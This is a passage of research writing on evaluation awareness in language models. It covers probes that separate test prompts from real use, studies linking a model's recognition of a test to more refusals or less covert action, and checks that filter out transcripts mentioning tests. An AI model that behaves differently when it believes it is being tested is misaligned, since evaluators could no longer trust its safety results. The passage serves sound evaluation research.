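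Counting remarks probably misses many cases. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes to distinguish test prompts from real conversations, and did better than chance in all six open models. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score hardly predicted which answers contained one. The probe may partly respond to other differences between the two kinds of prompt, so its success does not prove that the models had concluded they were in a test.

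The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' spontaneous remarks about tests to more refusals and higher safety scores. A blatantly harmful request could cause both the remark and the refusal, so experiments that change the model's awareness are better evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes research in which adding thoughts about a test to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. In related experiments on models' internal activations, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that spontaneous remarks about tests have little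 effect on the behaviour of reasoning models.

A simple check is to remove the transcripts in which the model mentions a test and repeat the analysis. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this when comparing hints in a user's message with hints in the output of a software tool. The filter removed 2.7% of the transcripts with user-message hints and 0.9% of those with tool-output hints, and the difference between the two groups hardly changed. The check is less useful when a model mentions tests in nearly half of its transcripts, because the rest may not be typical. It also misses every case where the model recognised the test without saying so.

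A model has less obvious reason to hide miracles from a tester than to hide misbehaviour, but a strange prompt could still change how it writes. In the story experiment, the researcher could take the 200 scenarios from real users' requests and add the five levels to those, much as Williams and colleagues used past ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. Prompts at the required level would still look unusual, but the neutral prompts, which matter most for forecasting ordinary use, would be ones that people had written.
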